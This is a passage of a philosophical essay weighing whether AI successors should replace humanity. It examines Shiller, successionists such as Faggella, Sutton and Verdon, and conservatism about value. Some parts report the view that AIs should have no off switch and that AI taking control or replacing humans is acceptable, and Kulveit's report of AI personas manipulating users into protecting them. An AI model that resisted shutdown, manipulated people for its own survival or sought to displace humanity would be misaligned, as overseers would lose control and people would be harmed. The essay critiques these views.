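This holds for any threshold below 9.5. But if the threshold is above 8, both populations would make the world worse, and a critical-level theorist would prefer that neither existed. If one had to exist, she would choose the artificial population at thresholds up to 9.5. At higher thresholds she would choose the human population, because it has fewer people.

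People who accept Broome's intuition of neutrality cannot decide by comparing the totals, because on their view the existence of the extra 200 people adds no value. They might still think it is better for whoever exists to live at 8 than at 5, for the reason that applied to the two promises. That would give some support to replacement, but less than a difference of 1,900 would.

Someone who thinks humanity has final value can accept the arithmetic but deny that it settles the choice. The sums include only welfare, so she would add the value of humanity itself to the human side before comparing the totals. Frick would presumably do this.

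Shiller does not choose a theory of why people should care about future generations. The reason might be, he says, to create as many people as possible at the highest levels of well-being, or to make those who exist as well off as possible. On these figures, either aim would favour the machines.

The example also places humans and artificial people on a single scale of welfare. We can roughly compare two humans because they have similar bodies and want many of the same things. It would be much harder to tell whether the life of an artificial person who needed no sleep and never felt pain should be rated 8 or 2, and the case for replacement could depend on the answer.

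### Imperfection and diversity

One objection to Shiller is that human lives are good partly because of their difficulties. An achievement means more if failure was possible, and a life in which people got whatever they wanted might be happy but meaningless. He grants this but thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. Nobody teaches their children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate being solvent later. And if some imperfections do make life better, people could make artificial creatures who have them, such as creatures who die, who have gambling problems, or who look for love and usually fail because of their own insecurities.

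This shows that a perfect life need not be easy, and that humans are not the only beings who can struggle. It also makes the relationship between the creatures and their makers odd. A man who learned that somebody had deliberately given him a gambling problem to enrich his life would have a grievance, even if it did. Humans can't blame anyone in this way for most of their flaws.

He also considers the suggestion that humans could improve themselves instead of being replaced, but he expects building good lives from scratch to be easier than repairing existing ones.

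Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, so they should be preserved for the same reasons as gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales. Shiller agrees that filling the earth with identical artificial creatures would be a loss, however happy they were. But humans are fairly similar to one another in body, mind and goals, and designers could make artificial creatures far more varied with the same resources. If natural diversity is what matters, humans have been disastrous for it. People could support a large artificial population on part of the earth and return the rest to nature.

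That last suggestion fits badly with his idea that people should perhaps end all animal life. He could reply that he is only arguing from the values of people who love nature, but then he could not promise them that the forests would stay.

Shiller also doubts that it is fair to create people with worse lives to make the world more varied. One can value disabled people's place in society, for instance, without thinking it permissible to disable someone. This argument is persuasive when variety is the only reason for creating people, but less so when they would have good lives by any ordinary standard, as many humans do.

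His replies do not apply to everyone who compares humanity with whales. People who want to save the blue whale are rarely worried about the number of species. They would not be satisfied if engineers let the blue whale die out and made ten new kinds of whale, even though the sea would then be more diverse.

### The ways out

Shiller knows that many readers will find his conclusion so hard to accept that they will decide at least one of his assumptions is false. He sees three points at which they might reject the argument.

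They can deny that anyone could create artificial minds, or that people could ever know they had. He calls this very reasonable, especially the doubt about whether we could know, but precarious for someone who is certain that replacement would be bad. A better understanding of the brain might remove the doubt, but the moral question would remain.

They can say that people owe little to future generations. Some philosophers have defended versions of this view in response to the nonidentity problem, but he considers it extreme, and it would remove a main reason for worrying about climate change.

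Or they can say that humans have a value that nothing could easily replace. Shiller finds it hard to see what this value could be if machines can have every human capacity. He considers naturalness, meaning being the product of undirected natural forces, which machines lack by definition, but he thinks it would be ad hoc to make this a chief virtue.

The preservation argument relies on this last option. He is right that naturalness is a weak candidate, but it is only one fact about where humans come from. He does not consider whether humanity might be valuable because of its particular history, or whether people might have a reason to keep something that exists even when they could make something with equally good qualities.

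### Successionists in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, people who work on AI were defending the idea of replacing humanity with AI at public and semi-public events. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 on the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. The attendees included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. When the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish, the organiser told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

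The organiser was Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher. He told the audience they could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "cosmic questions" instead. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further and have experiences humans cannot imagine, perhaps people should let it.

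In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026), who says he used to believe in replacement, understands Faggella to be arguing that humans have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. But Faggella does not welcome every AI that might take over. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, he asks AI researchers and policy experts how people should define and create a worthy successor. When Robert Wright interviewed him for the NonZero Newsletter (2026), they also discussed kinds of succession to avoid. Faggella wants a handover to something better and is prepared for humans to disappear as a result, which is different from wanting them dead.

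His comparison omits a step, because one torch can light another and keep burning. People could create conscious machines and go on living beside them. To show that humans should also step aside, he needs something like Shiller's claim that machines could live better lives on the resources humans use. That claim would not become pressing for a long time in a galaxy with room for both.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award, the highest award in his field, in 2025. He thinks AIs are more like children than like other inventions, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which draws on an essay in the Wall Street Journal. He says parents would not want a button that turned their child off whenever it did the wrong thing, yet much of the discussion about AI assumes that people should have such a button for AIs. When the essayist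 asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

That is much less than wishing for extinction, but his comparison with children is no reason to be calm about it. Parents who would never want an off switch for their children would still call the police if their grown son set out to kill the neighbours. The remark about DNA is also irrelevant to most people who want humanity to continue. Frick values a form of life and Panickssery values her own kind, and neither has to think DNA is sacred to do so.

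The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. According to Vox, he has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He argues from physics that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, that the universe strongly favours futures in which this happens, and that people should help bring them about.

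Verdon is closer to being indifferent to human extinction than to wanting it, since he would presumably be content with humans if they captured the most energy. But he gives no reason to want what the universe tends towards. A forest fire captures energy and turns it into entropy very quickly, but that doesn't give anyone a duty to start one. A galaxy of unconscious machines could also fully meet his standard, but Shiller would see no point in creating it, because it would contain nobody who was better off.

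Not everyone who shares Verdon's enthusiasm is a successionist. The investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he has written that humans will always be the masters of technology.

Others accept replacement or loss of control without recommending either. At the New York event, a researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Someone who builds AI at a leading lab told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but much better than everyone dying, and that he saw no alternative. He was predicting who will be in charge, and nothing he said suggests that he wants humans gone.

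News coverage does not always distinguish between these attitudes. Frank Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* covers the same Wall Street Journal essay, by David A. Price, that quoted Sutton. The headline refers to a hope, but the article describes some of these figures as "pretty okay" with humanity being replaced.

On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk, who had once defended humanity in an argument with Larry Page, wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace our species. The comparison suggests that humanity's job is to start something else, but it leaves open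 what should happen to humans afterwards.

Émile Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the word "successionism" draws attention away from a larger group. According to Torres, many influential people in Silicon Valley expect posthumans to take over from biological humans but hope to become those posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. They reject replacement by AI systems that have no such connection to them. At the symposium, Samuel met a biologist with a similar view, who wanted AI to work out how humans should merge with it and thought only a select group would make the transition. People like this favour a form of enhancement, so supporting enhancement does not by itself show that someone wants the present human species to continue.

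It is uncertain how common these views are. Vox describes successionism as influential and no longer fringe, while Shapiro calls its supporters a growing but still small group, and neither gives a count.

### Why AI builders might find the view attractive

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit sets aside whether these ideas are true and tries to explain why people pass them on. Ideas can spread because they are useful or because social media amplifies them, but they can also spread by relieving an uncomfortable conflict between a person's beliefs.

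Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument that much more powerful minds might take control from humans, but they do the work anyway. This is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to see themselves as good. Kulveit adds that it is sad to think of humans becoming obsolete, frightening to think of them all dying, and unpleasant to be on the losing side of history. People also find it hard to reconcile warnings about AI with several centuries of experience that technology usually makes life better.

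Successionism removes all of this discomfort. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, someone who builds it is a hero on the right side of history, and the future will be good. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AGI development, but acknowledges that most of them relieve it in other ways, such as by thinking that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build AGI first.

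The case for artificial successors draws on several existing ideas. Some people think humans are cruel and irrational, or deserve to lose their place because of what they have done to other animals. Campaigns against racism taught people to admire those who extend moral concern to outsiders, so resistance to digital minds can look like bigotry. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", which makes it seem natural for them to inherit the world. Some writers, including Barnett, describe the automation of work as something people can speed up but not prevent.

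Kulveit also thinks AI systems have begun to spread such ideas. In unmoderated settings, the AI personas that last are often those that claim to be conscious, form attachments with users and persuade people to protect them. Companies discourage these traits because they want their products to seem harmless. The survival of such personas counts against Shiller's assumption that artificial minds would escape our vices. He blames those vices on evolution, which rewarded survival over well-being. If AI personas survive by manipulating people, a similar process could give machines vices too.

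The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to support it. One could test it by checking whether people become more sympathetic to replacement after they take jobs at AI companies, or whether people who are already sympathetic are more likely to apply.

Even if the explanation is correct, it does not show that successionism is false, because people can believe true things for bad reasons. A smoker might believe a lump is harmless because he wants it to be, and still be right. To judge whether humanity should make way for artificial successors, one has to examine Shiller's principles and assumptions. The builder's dilemma would explain why he holds his view only if he had AI work to justify, but he published his argument in a bioethics journal.

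A commenter on the post complained that it was bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and said that somebody could write a very similar piece about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the spread of pessimism about AI, and that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of the ideology. If that is right, the explanation would make people doubt a true view as readily as a false one, so their doubt would not be evidence that the view was false.

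Successionists can explain their opponents' beliefs in a similar way. Shiller says that creatures attached to their own existence will naturally hesitate to accept his conclusion, and that such attachments lead to well-known biases in favour of one's own sex, race or species. Panickssery says her preference for her own kind is hardwired. Evolution may well explain that preference, but that doesn't settle whether she is entitled to keep it.

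An explanation like Kulveit's is more useful when people rely on someone's authority rather than on that person's arguments. If people who build AI have a strong motive to feel relaxed about AI replacing humanity, their calm is poor evidence that replacement wouldn't be so bad, even when one of them has won a Turing Award. The same caution applies to a novelist who fears for her income and finds it obvious that machines could never deserve to inherit the world.

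Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, and he separately lists some arguments against it. He points out that its defenders often start with the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then act as if they had defended whatever succession is likely to happen if nobody prevents it. Shiller's argument supports only the modest claim. It applies only if nobody is forced to accept the change and people have good reason to think the successors' lives would be excellent. A company that lost control of its systems while racing a competitor could not use this argument to justify the result.

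Kulveit also argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about replacement are force and trickery. Shiller would have to rely on a third way, persuasion. But Kulveit thinks people should not try to settle the matter yet, because humans could become much wiser, both individually and together. He would view a handover to machines that a wiser humanity chose after reflection very differently from one that competition forced on people today.

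## Whether to keep what exists when something better could replace it

Shiller assumes that if people could make something better than humanity, the fact that humanity already exists would give them no reason to keep it. People do not usually treat what they love as replaceable in this way. A man with an old, slow dog would not swap it for a puppy with a better temper, even if he agreed that the puppy was the better dog. If he is right to refuse, people might also be right to keep humanity when machines would do better.

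### Cohen's defence of existing value

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when more valuable ones could replace them. He had no sympathy for the British Conservative Party. According to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to the collection that reprints the essay, he was responding to a proposal that All Souls, his Oxford college, accept outside money.

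Cohen describes three attitudes. Particular valuing means valuing a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount or kind of value in it. Personal valuing means valuing something for its special relation to oneself, as Cohen valued a favourite pencil eraser he did not think was worth much. Accepting the given means recognising that people should not shape everything to suit their own aims. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Travis Quigley (2024) quotes Cohen's remark that an "attitude of universal mastery over everything" is repugnant and, at the limit, insane.

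Personal valuing gives a reason to preserve humanity that, like Panickssery's, only people who care about humanity have. Particular valuing would give a reason to any observer. Accepting the given counts against replacing humanity, but also against enhancing it. Quigley notes that one of Cohen's examples is a man who slowly replaces his "fleshly parts" with artificial ones.

Cohen focuses mostly on particular valuing. Like Frick, he thinks that valuing a thing properly rules out indifference to its destruction, because anything valuable in itself is worth cherishing. But someone who cares only about value has nothing to regret once an equally good replacement arrives. That person would readily swap a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso, which treats the Tintoretto as a mere container for beauty. Cohen remarks that one can decide to value a thing until something better comes along, but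 one cannot in the same way decide to "cherish this until something better comes along". Someone might correctly predict that they will do so, but making that prediction is different from deciding to cherish the thing.

The weak point is the claim that everything valuable in itself is worth cherishing, whether or not anyone is attached to it. A critic can grant that people would refuse to trade their spouses for better ones, but attribute this to love, which is good to have even though it distorts preferences. The critic says that without love or some other attachment, a thing's value is only a reason to want as much value as possible. If so, particular valuing is just personal valuing, and a visitor from another planet would have no reason to mind if machines replaced humanity.

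### Ten against twelve

Suppose an existing thing is worth 10 and its replacement would be worth 12. Someone who only wants as much value as possible would make the exchange. Ralf Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, states the condition under which a conservative would agree to it. If $x$ is the value of the existing thing, $y$ the value of the replacement and $\Delta(x)$ the extra weight that the existing thing gets for being the particular thing it is, she should replace it only when

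$$y-x>\Delta(x)$$

If the extra weight is 3, she keeps the thing worth 10, because the replacement, worth 12, is better by only 2. She would give it up for something worth 14. Her loyalty leaves her with 10 when she could have had 12, and Cohen admits this when he calls conservatism "an expensive taste".

The weight could also be a multiplier. Quigley suggests, as an illustration, that a reasonable conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it is, while an indefensibly extreme conservative might treat it as three times as valuable. With a multiplier of 1.2, an existing thing worth 10 would tie with a replacement worth 12. In the hypothetical case used to test Shiller's thesis, the humans had a total welfare of 500 and the artificial people 2,400, so a conservative would need a multiplier above 4.8 to prefer the humans. Ordinary conservatism might therefore give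 a reason to keep humanity when the replacement is slightly better, but not when it is vastly better.

The size of the steps also matters. Suppose ten successive replacements, each worth 2 more than what it replaces, would raise the value from 10 to 30. A conservative who gives each existing thing an extra weight of 3 would refuse the first replacement and so never reach 30, though she would accept something worth 30 if offered it at the start. Panickssery holds the opposite view, that gradual change is easier to accept than a sudden leap. The conservative can reply that gradual change often alters a thing without replacing it, as when a town rebuilds its houses one by one. She then has to say which changes humanity could survive.

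Bader thinks the extra weight causes trouble because the replacement will also have it once it exists. Before the exchange, the conservative values the original at 13 and the replacement at 12, so she objects. Afterwards, the replacement's own extra weight raises its value to 15, compared with 13 for the original, so she should be glad the exchange happened. If AGI systems replaced humanity, conservatives alive at the time would have reason to lament it, but those born later would have reason to celebrate it.

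This could also make mistakes permanent. Suppose there are two possible replacements, one worth 12 and one worth 14. The conservative should choose the one worth 14. But if somebody wrongly makes the one worth 12, it counts for 15 because it now exists, and she should no longer replace it with the better one. If a company rushed out a mediocre successor to humanity, the conservative's principle would then favor keeping that successor, even though creating it violated the principle.

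Bader also asks whether people should have a matching bias against bad things that exist. Such a bias could lead them to make the world steadily worse through steps that each look like an improvement. For example, something worth −10 would count as −13, so replacing it with something worth −12 would seem better. Once the replacement existed, it would count as −15, so replacing it with something worth −14 would seem better too. Cohen can avoid this by applying the bias only to good things, but he then needs to explain why it doesn't apply to bad ones.

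Bader suggests treating existing things as having a status that people must respect, instead of assigning them extra value. A person's right not to be killed works this way, since it does not consist in her being worth slightly more than whoever might replace her.

### Three kinds of conservatism

Jacob Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021) develops a view of this kind after examining two others. Nebel uses the term "existential conservatism" for Cohen's position, which protects any existing thing that has final value.

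Nebel agrees with Cohen that people should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but he doubts that this implies a reason to keep them. Someone who loses a dress that belonged to Princess Diana while acquiring another of Diana's dresses need not regret the exchange, even though she values both for more than their usefulness. Quigley reports a similar example from Samuel Scheffler, in which a painter called Jill cares about making particular paintings, not about the total amount of beauty in the world, and has no special interest in preserving art. Quigley adds that Jill might even destroy one of her paintings to make another that she knows will be worse.

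Under existential conservatism, we would also preserve too much. A sandcastle, a chalk drawing on a pavement or a good party need not last for ever. A pleasant sensation has final value, but a person should swap it for a slightly more pleasant one if they can.

Existential conservatism also favours whatever exists now, however recently it arrived. Suppose scholars own a forged second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, written by Averroes, and could recover the lost original only by destroying the forgery. Nebel thinks they would have reason to do it, but existential conservatism favours the forgery because it is the one that exists. He also imagines that All Souls admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. Cohen would surely want to reverse the changes, but the principle gives him a reason to preserve the changed college and none to restore the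 old one. An existential conservative would defend humanity today, but she would defend the machines if they had replaced humanity last year, even if removing them could bring people back.

On Scheffler's version, attitudinal conservatism, people have reason to preserve valuable things that they themselves value. In his sense, valuing something means being attached to it, and people can be attached only to things they are acquainted with. This explains why people favour existing things, since nobody can be attached to a replacement that does not exist yet. It can also explain why scholars would stay loyal to the lost Aristotle for a while and why loyalty to the old All Souls would eventually fade.

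Nebel mainly objects that attitudinal conservatism protects too little. He does not value opera, Christianity, Slavic literature or other people's children, but he thinks it would be wrong to let them perish when he could easily prevent it, even to make way for things he does value. He also thinks people have reason to preserve wildernesses and planets that nobody has ever seen. This gap is serious when humanity is at stake. The principle gives most people a reason to preserve humanity, because they value it, but an engineer who feels no attachment to humanity would have only the reason that other people would suffer from its loss.

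Quigley is content with that result. He argues that people become attached to familiar things, and that the pain of losing them is a reason to keep them. He doubts that remote planets have moral claims, and thinks a theory of conservatism should explain an everyday disposition that nearly everyone shares. He justifies this disposition by its effects. Someone who always looks for improvements, whether in her marriage or her furniture, will be less happy than someone who accepts much of what she has.

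This is a sensible account of why people keep their old cars and houses, but it gives weak support to preserving humanity. If the reason to keep something is the pain of losing what is familiar, the reason is only as strong as the pain. In the peaceful-replacement case, the last generations would feel little of it, because they live contentedly among machines they have known all their lives. Quigley also allows that people can be attached to things they have only imagined. He thinks it is better to build someone the dream house she has spent years designing than a slightly better one she has never thought about. By the same reasoning, an engineer who has spent twenty years imagining AGI would have a reason to build it.

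Nebel's own version is object-affecting conservatism. Some things, most clearly people, have what he calls status-value, meaning they are worth caring about for their own sakes. If something has status-value, we have reason to want things to go well for it, and therefore to preserve it when that would be good for it. This holds even if a replacement would be just as worth caring about.

Many philosophers hold that coming into existence cannot be better for someone than never existing, and the preference for existing things follows from this claim. A woman who dies young has a worse life than if she had lived longer, so there is a reason to save her for her own sake. If a person is never created, there is no one to be worse off. The preference does not apply to pleasure, because people want pleasure for the sake of whoever feels it and not for its own sake. A pavement drawing might be worse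 off if rain washed it away an hour after the artist finished, but not if it faded when she meant it to.

This is the most promising of the three for defending humanity against machines that do not exist yet, because it needs no attachment and does not treat people as containers for value. Quigley objects that it does not clearly favour restoring a lost original when the replacement is equally worth caring about. This objection does not affect the decision whether to give humanity up, because it only concerns whether to bring humanity back after it is lost.

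### Whether humanity itself can be harmed

No individual human is worse off in the peaceful-replacement case, so object-affecting conservatism gives a reason against replacement only if replacement is bad for something else. The candidate here is humanity, as a species or a lineage.

Philosophers disagree about which things have a good of their own, and Nebel describes a range of views. The narrowest is that only sentient beings do. Others hold that water is good for a plant, that sharpening is good for a tool, or that things can go well or badly for a natural kind. The broadest is that every object has a good of its own. Nebel prefers the broader views but does not insist on them, and he finds it natural to say that bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem.

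We can just as naturally say that the tiger, as a species, is doing badly. This can be true even when individual tigers are doing well, since every living tiger could be well fed while too few cubs were born to replace them. Humanity could do badly in the same way. If being able to do well or badly is enough for something to have a good of its own, extinction is about as bad for humanity as anything could be.

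But a thing can have a good that nobody has reason to promote. Nebel's example is the Nazi Party, which can do well or badly but is not worth caring about for its own sake. So showing that extinction would be bad for humanity does not show that humanity, in addition to the people in it, has status-value. Anyone who thinks that only beings with a point of view are worth caring about for their own sakes will deny that it does. Frick would say that it does, and object-affecting conservatism cannot settle which view is right.

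It is harder to see how a species could be wronged than how it could be harmed. A person who is wronged has a claim that somebody has violated, and she can usually waive it. A lineage cannot make or waive a claim, except perhaps through its members. If their choices count as humanity's, then humanity has agreed to its own end in the peaceful-replacement case, because each couple freely chose to have few children. Someone who agrees to a harm may still suffer it, as a smoker does, but it is much harder to say that anybody has wronged her.

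The good of a lineage can also conflict with the good of its members. Forcing women to have more children might help a shrinking population recover, but it would be monstrous. So if humanity has a good of its own, it must count for far less than the basic claims of individual people.

### Whether history makes the old thing better

A consequentialist, who judges acts by how much value they produce, can deny that people need a special principle to protect old things. Reuben Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that historical significance may itself be a source of final value. If the existing thing was valued at 10 without counting its history, and its history is worth another 3, then it is worth 13 and a consequentialist should keep it.

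The sums look the same as Cohen's, but the 3 now measures what has happened to the thing, so a replacement does not acquire the same amount merely by coming into existence. After the exchange, people have lost 13 and gained 12, so they still have reason to regret it. This removes the inconsistency that Bader found, but it also gives new things little protection. There would be no reason to keep a song written last week if a slightly better one could replace it, even though its composer might already cherish it.

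Sass thinks the consequentialist explanation is incomplete, because people may have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than the amount of value in them would suggest. Suppose a new building on the site of a medieval abbey would, over many centuries, become slightly more significant than the abbey would have been. A consequentialist who counts history as value should be willing to demolish the abbey, but many people would refuse. Sass suggests that a conservative could appeal to respect for a heritage, or to the virtue of having the right kind of connection with it.

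Humanity has about 300,000 years of history, so this reply might seem to make it very hard to replace. The difficulty is that machines might inherit the history. Human beings would have designed them and taught them from human books. If machines worth 12 for their other qualities inherited a fraction $f$ of a history worth 3, the comparison would be

$$12+3f \quad\text{against}\quad 13$$

On these figures, the machines would come out ahead if they inherited more than a third of the value.

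Some ways of carrying on a history seem to preserve more of it than others, though nobody can calculate the fraction preserved. Esperanto took much of its vocabulary from languages descended from Latin, but Italian continues Latin in a way that Esperanto does not, because Italians learned to speak from their parents in an unbroken line back to the Romans. A library of Latin books preserves a record of the language even if nobody speaks it. Machines that studied human history would preserve at least as much of it as the library preserves of Latin. Whether they would preserve as much as Italian does depends on what it takes to be a descendant.

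A defender of humanity can also argue that a living thing's history has value partly because it is still going on. Sass mentions in a note that the significance of the Pyramids does not depend on the survival of the civilisation that built them, but that people may have stronger reason to preserve sacred burial sites when a living community cares about them. In a world of machines, the Pyramids would keep much of their significance, but no descendants of the people buried at those sites would be left to care about them.

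### A thing that ends and a thing that begins

If a consequentialist can explain so many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's history towards its value, it is hard to know whether anyone has a bias towards existing things. O'Brien tries to isolate this bias in *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021). He argues that judgments about Cohen's examples do not favour Cohen's thesis over ordinary views about value.

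He then offers a case he calls Mirrored Histories, which Quigley describes in simplified form. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, then ceases to exist forever. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. It exists for equally long in both. One can also stipulate that the person choosing between them would live alongside it in either history, so she has no selfish reason to prefer the one in which it lasts.

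Someone who still prefers the history without the destruction seems to think that the end of a valuable thing is bad in a way that is not reflected in the total value. O'Brien concludes that, for people who share Cohen's attitude, the case supports his thesis over a wide range of rival views. He also thinks the case suggests another explanation of such judgments.

Quigley doubts that such an abstract preference could explain people's loyalty to their homes and colleges. Cohen said that every sane person is somewhat conservative, but someone indifferent between the two histories would not seem insane. The case also doesn't involve replacement, since nothing follows the thing that ends. A person could prefer that humanity begin rather than end, other things being equal, and still welcome a successor.

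### Status quo bias

People's preference for what they already have may be a mistake. In *The Reversal Test*, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. In one experiment they describe, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate, then let them trade. About 90 per cent kept what they had, even though about half had probably received the gift they liked less.

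Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may have grown fond of their mugs and chocolate, which would not be irrational. Fondness is less likely to explain the results of a study of Californian electricity customers. Researchers asked two groups, one with reliable supplies and one with frequent failures, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price.

| Customers | Kept their existing service | Chose the other group's service |
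|---|---|---|
| Reliable supply | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Unreliable supply | 58.3% | 5.8% |

It is hard to believe that so many people had become attached to power cuts.

Bostrom and Ord suspect that the same bias lies behind much opposition to enhancing human intelligence. They propose asking opponents whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Most would say no. They must then believe that the present level of intelligence happens to be about the best, and Bostrom and Ord think they need to give a reason for this belief. LessWrong's entry on the *reversal test* gives the similar example of asking people who object to longer lives whether they would like shorter ones.

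The test is awkward for anyone who wants to keep humanity exactly as it is, but it helps someone who prefers enhancement to AGI. She claims that humans should be the ones who become more intelligent, not that human intelligence is already at the right level.

It is less clear how to apply the test to replacement, because intelligence can go up or down, but a civilisation whose members are all human cannot become more human. One can instead reverse the starting point. Suppose conscious, happy machines had always run the earth and had found a way to create human beings, who would gradually replace them and be somewhat less happy. If people think the machines should refuse to be replaced, and also think humans should refuse to be replaced by machines, they prefer whoever is already there. A person who believes that humanity is better than any machine civilisation could not give both answers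 for that reason, but Cohen could give both because he never claimed that the existing thing was better.

That is also the conservative's answer to the charge of bias. The error Bostrom and Ord describe is wrongly judging that an option has better consequences because it is the status quo. They leave open whether consequences are all that matters. Cohen accepts that the replacement may be more valuable but says there is still a reason to keep the original. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that preferring the status quo can be fully rational, and that a reasonable bias towards existing things of value may explain why. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid the dispute by arguing that some of a thing's properties directly make it worth conserving, without any general preference for the status quo. Steve Clarke (2016) argues that people can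 meet the test's burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they supposed.

The conservative's answer rebuts the charge that she has miscalculated, but it does less to show that her principle is true. If people would cling to a randomly assigned mug or an unreliable electricity supply, their feeling that existing things deserve loyalty is weak evidence that those things deserve it. The feeling is better evidence when it survives reflection, as a father's love for his daughter would if he learned that he would have loved a different child just as much. A customer who learned that the other group was just as attached to its own electricity service might well decide to switch.

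### Every generation is replaced

In a little over a century, nearly everyone now alive will be dead, and other people will have taken their place. If conservatism protected particular human beings from replacement, it would have to count this as a loss on the same scale as replacement by machines.

Cohen can avoid that conclusion. Bader explains that by "existing" things Cohen means those that exist whatever people now decide, including some future ones. If the next generation is coming anyway, the bias favours it as much as it favours the present one, and nobody has to regret that one generation follows the other.

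A bias towards existing things does not help in choosing between children and machines. Bader considers a thing that is certain to give way to one of two replacements, where people can choose which. Some replacement is certain to exist, but which one depends on their choice, so the bias favours neither. The present generation is in the same position. It will die whatever it does, and if it can choose whether children or machines come after it, a bias towards existing individuals gives it no reason to choose children.

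The conservative therefore has to be loyal to something that outlasts individuals. All Souls is a good model, because its fellows retire and die while the college carries on. If humanity is like that, people who have children are continuing humanity, not replacing it. But new fellows belong to All Souls because the college elects them, not because they resemble the old ones, and humanity might similarly admit machines. Cohen's worry about outside money, however, implies that the college could keep every fellow and still lose what made it worth keeping. A conservative who opposes AGI has to explain why children who differ greatly from their ancestors would continue humanity, while machines that humans had made and taught would not.

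## Who counts as humanity's descendants

Anyone who wants humanity to continue needs a test of who belongs to it. If AI systems were humanity's offspring in the way that children are, a civilisation of machines would carry on the human lineage. The wish to preserve that lineage would then give no reason to prefer human enhancement to AGI.

People use at least four tests, often without separating them:

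- **Biological descent:** a being belongs if it comes from human parents through an unbroken line of reproduction.
- **Shared capacities:** a being belongs if it can do and feel what matters most in human life, such as reasoning, talking and making art.
- **Continuity of memory and culture:** a being belongs if it remembers or has learned what earlier people knew, and carries on from there.
- **Upbringing and mutual recognition:** a being belongs if people brought it up as one of their own and it regards them as its people.

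An ordinary child passes all four tests, so parents never have to decide which one matters. Machines and heavily altered humans could pass some and fail others.

### Why the survival of the species is not enough

On the simplest view, humanity's descendants are its biological descendants, and humanity lasts as long as the species *Homo sapiens* does. Finneron-Burns tests this view with three futures in which the species still exists.

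In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman. They can feed themselves and have children, but the population will never recover. A total utilitarian would think a few happy lives are better than none. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would ask what the point was, and doubts that anyone who works to prevent extinction would be satisfied to hear that a few happy people had survived.

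In the Stupid Virus thought experiment, an infection spreads around the world and destroys people's ability to reason. They are still *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer use complex language, write music or make scientific discoveries. Derek Parfit described people who think extinction would be terrible mainly because it would end the sciences, the arts and moral progress. Finneron-Burns points out that these people should think the virus is no better than extinction, because it would end the same things.

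In the Hell on Earth scenario, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a global tyranny or after a climate catastrophe, and extinction would at least stop the suffering.

The virus case is the strongest evidence that biological descent is not enough. An even simpler example is the cells that laboratories still grow from the tumour that killed Henrietta Lacks in 1951. They descend from her by an unbroken series of divisions, yet nobody would say that humanity had survived if only those cells remained.

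Hell on Earth, by contrast, seems to show that humanity can continue without flourishing. If a tyranny made everyone miserable for two centuries and then fell, we would say that humanity had suffered terribly, not that it had ended and a second humanity had begun. Finneron-Burns notices a similar ambiguity in the view of Frick, who might think that flourishing is part of what humanity is, or only that it makes humanity worth preserving. The second claim is more natural. The couple in Last Man Standing are likewise as human as anyone else, but their survival saves very little of what people valued.

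Frick's series of generations that know nothing of one another raises a further problem for the tests of biological descent and shared capacities. If the people in each generation were clever and happy, and invented their own songs and geometry, they would pass both tests, yet Frick thinks that much of humanity would be lost. Presumably nobody brought these people up, since parents would have passed on at least a language. Without an upbringing or any memory of its predecessors, each generation would be more like a separate, short-lived humanity than part of a single long-lived one.

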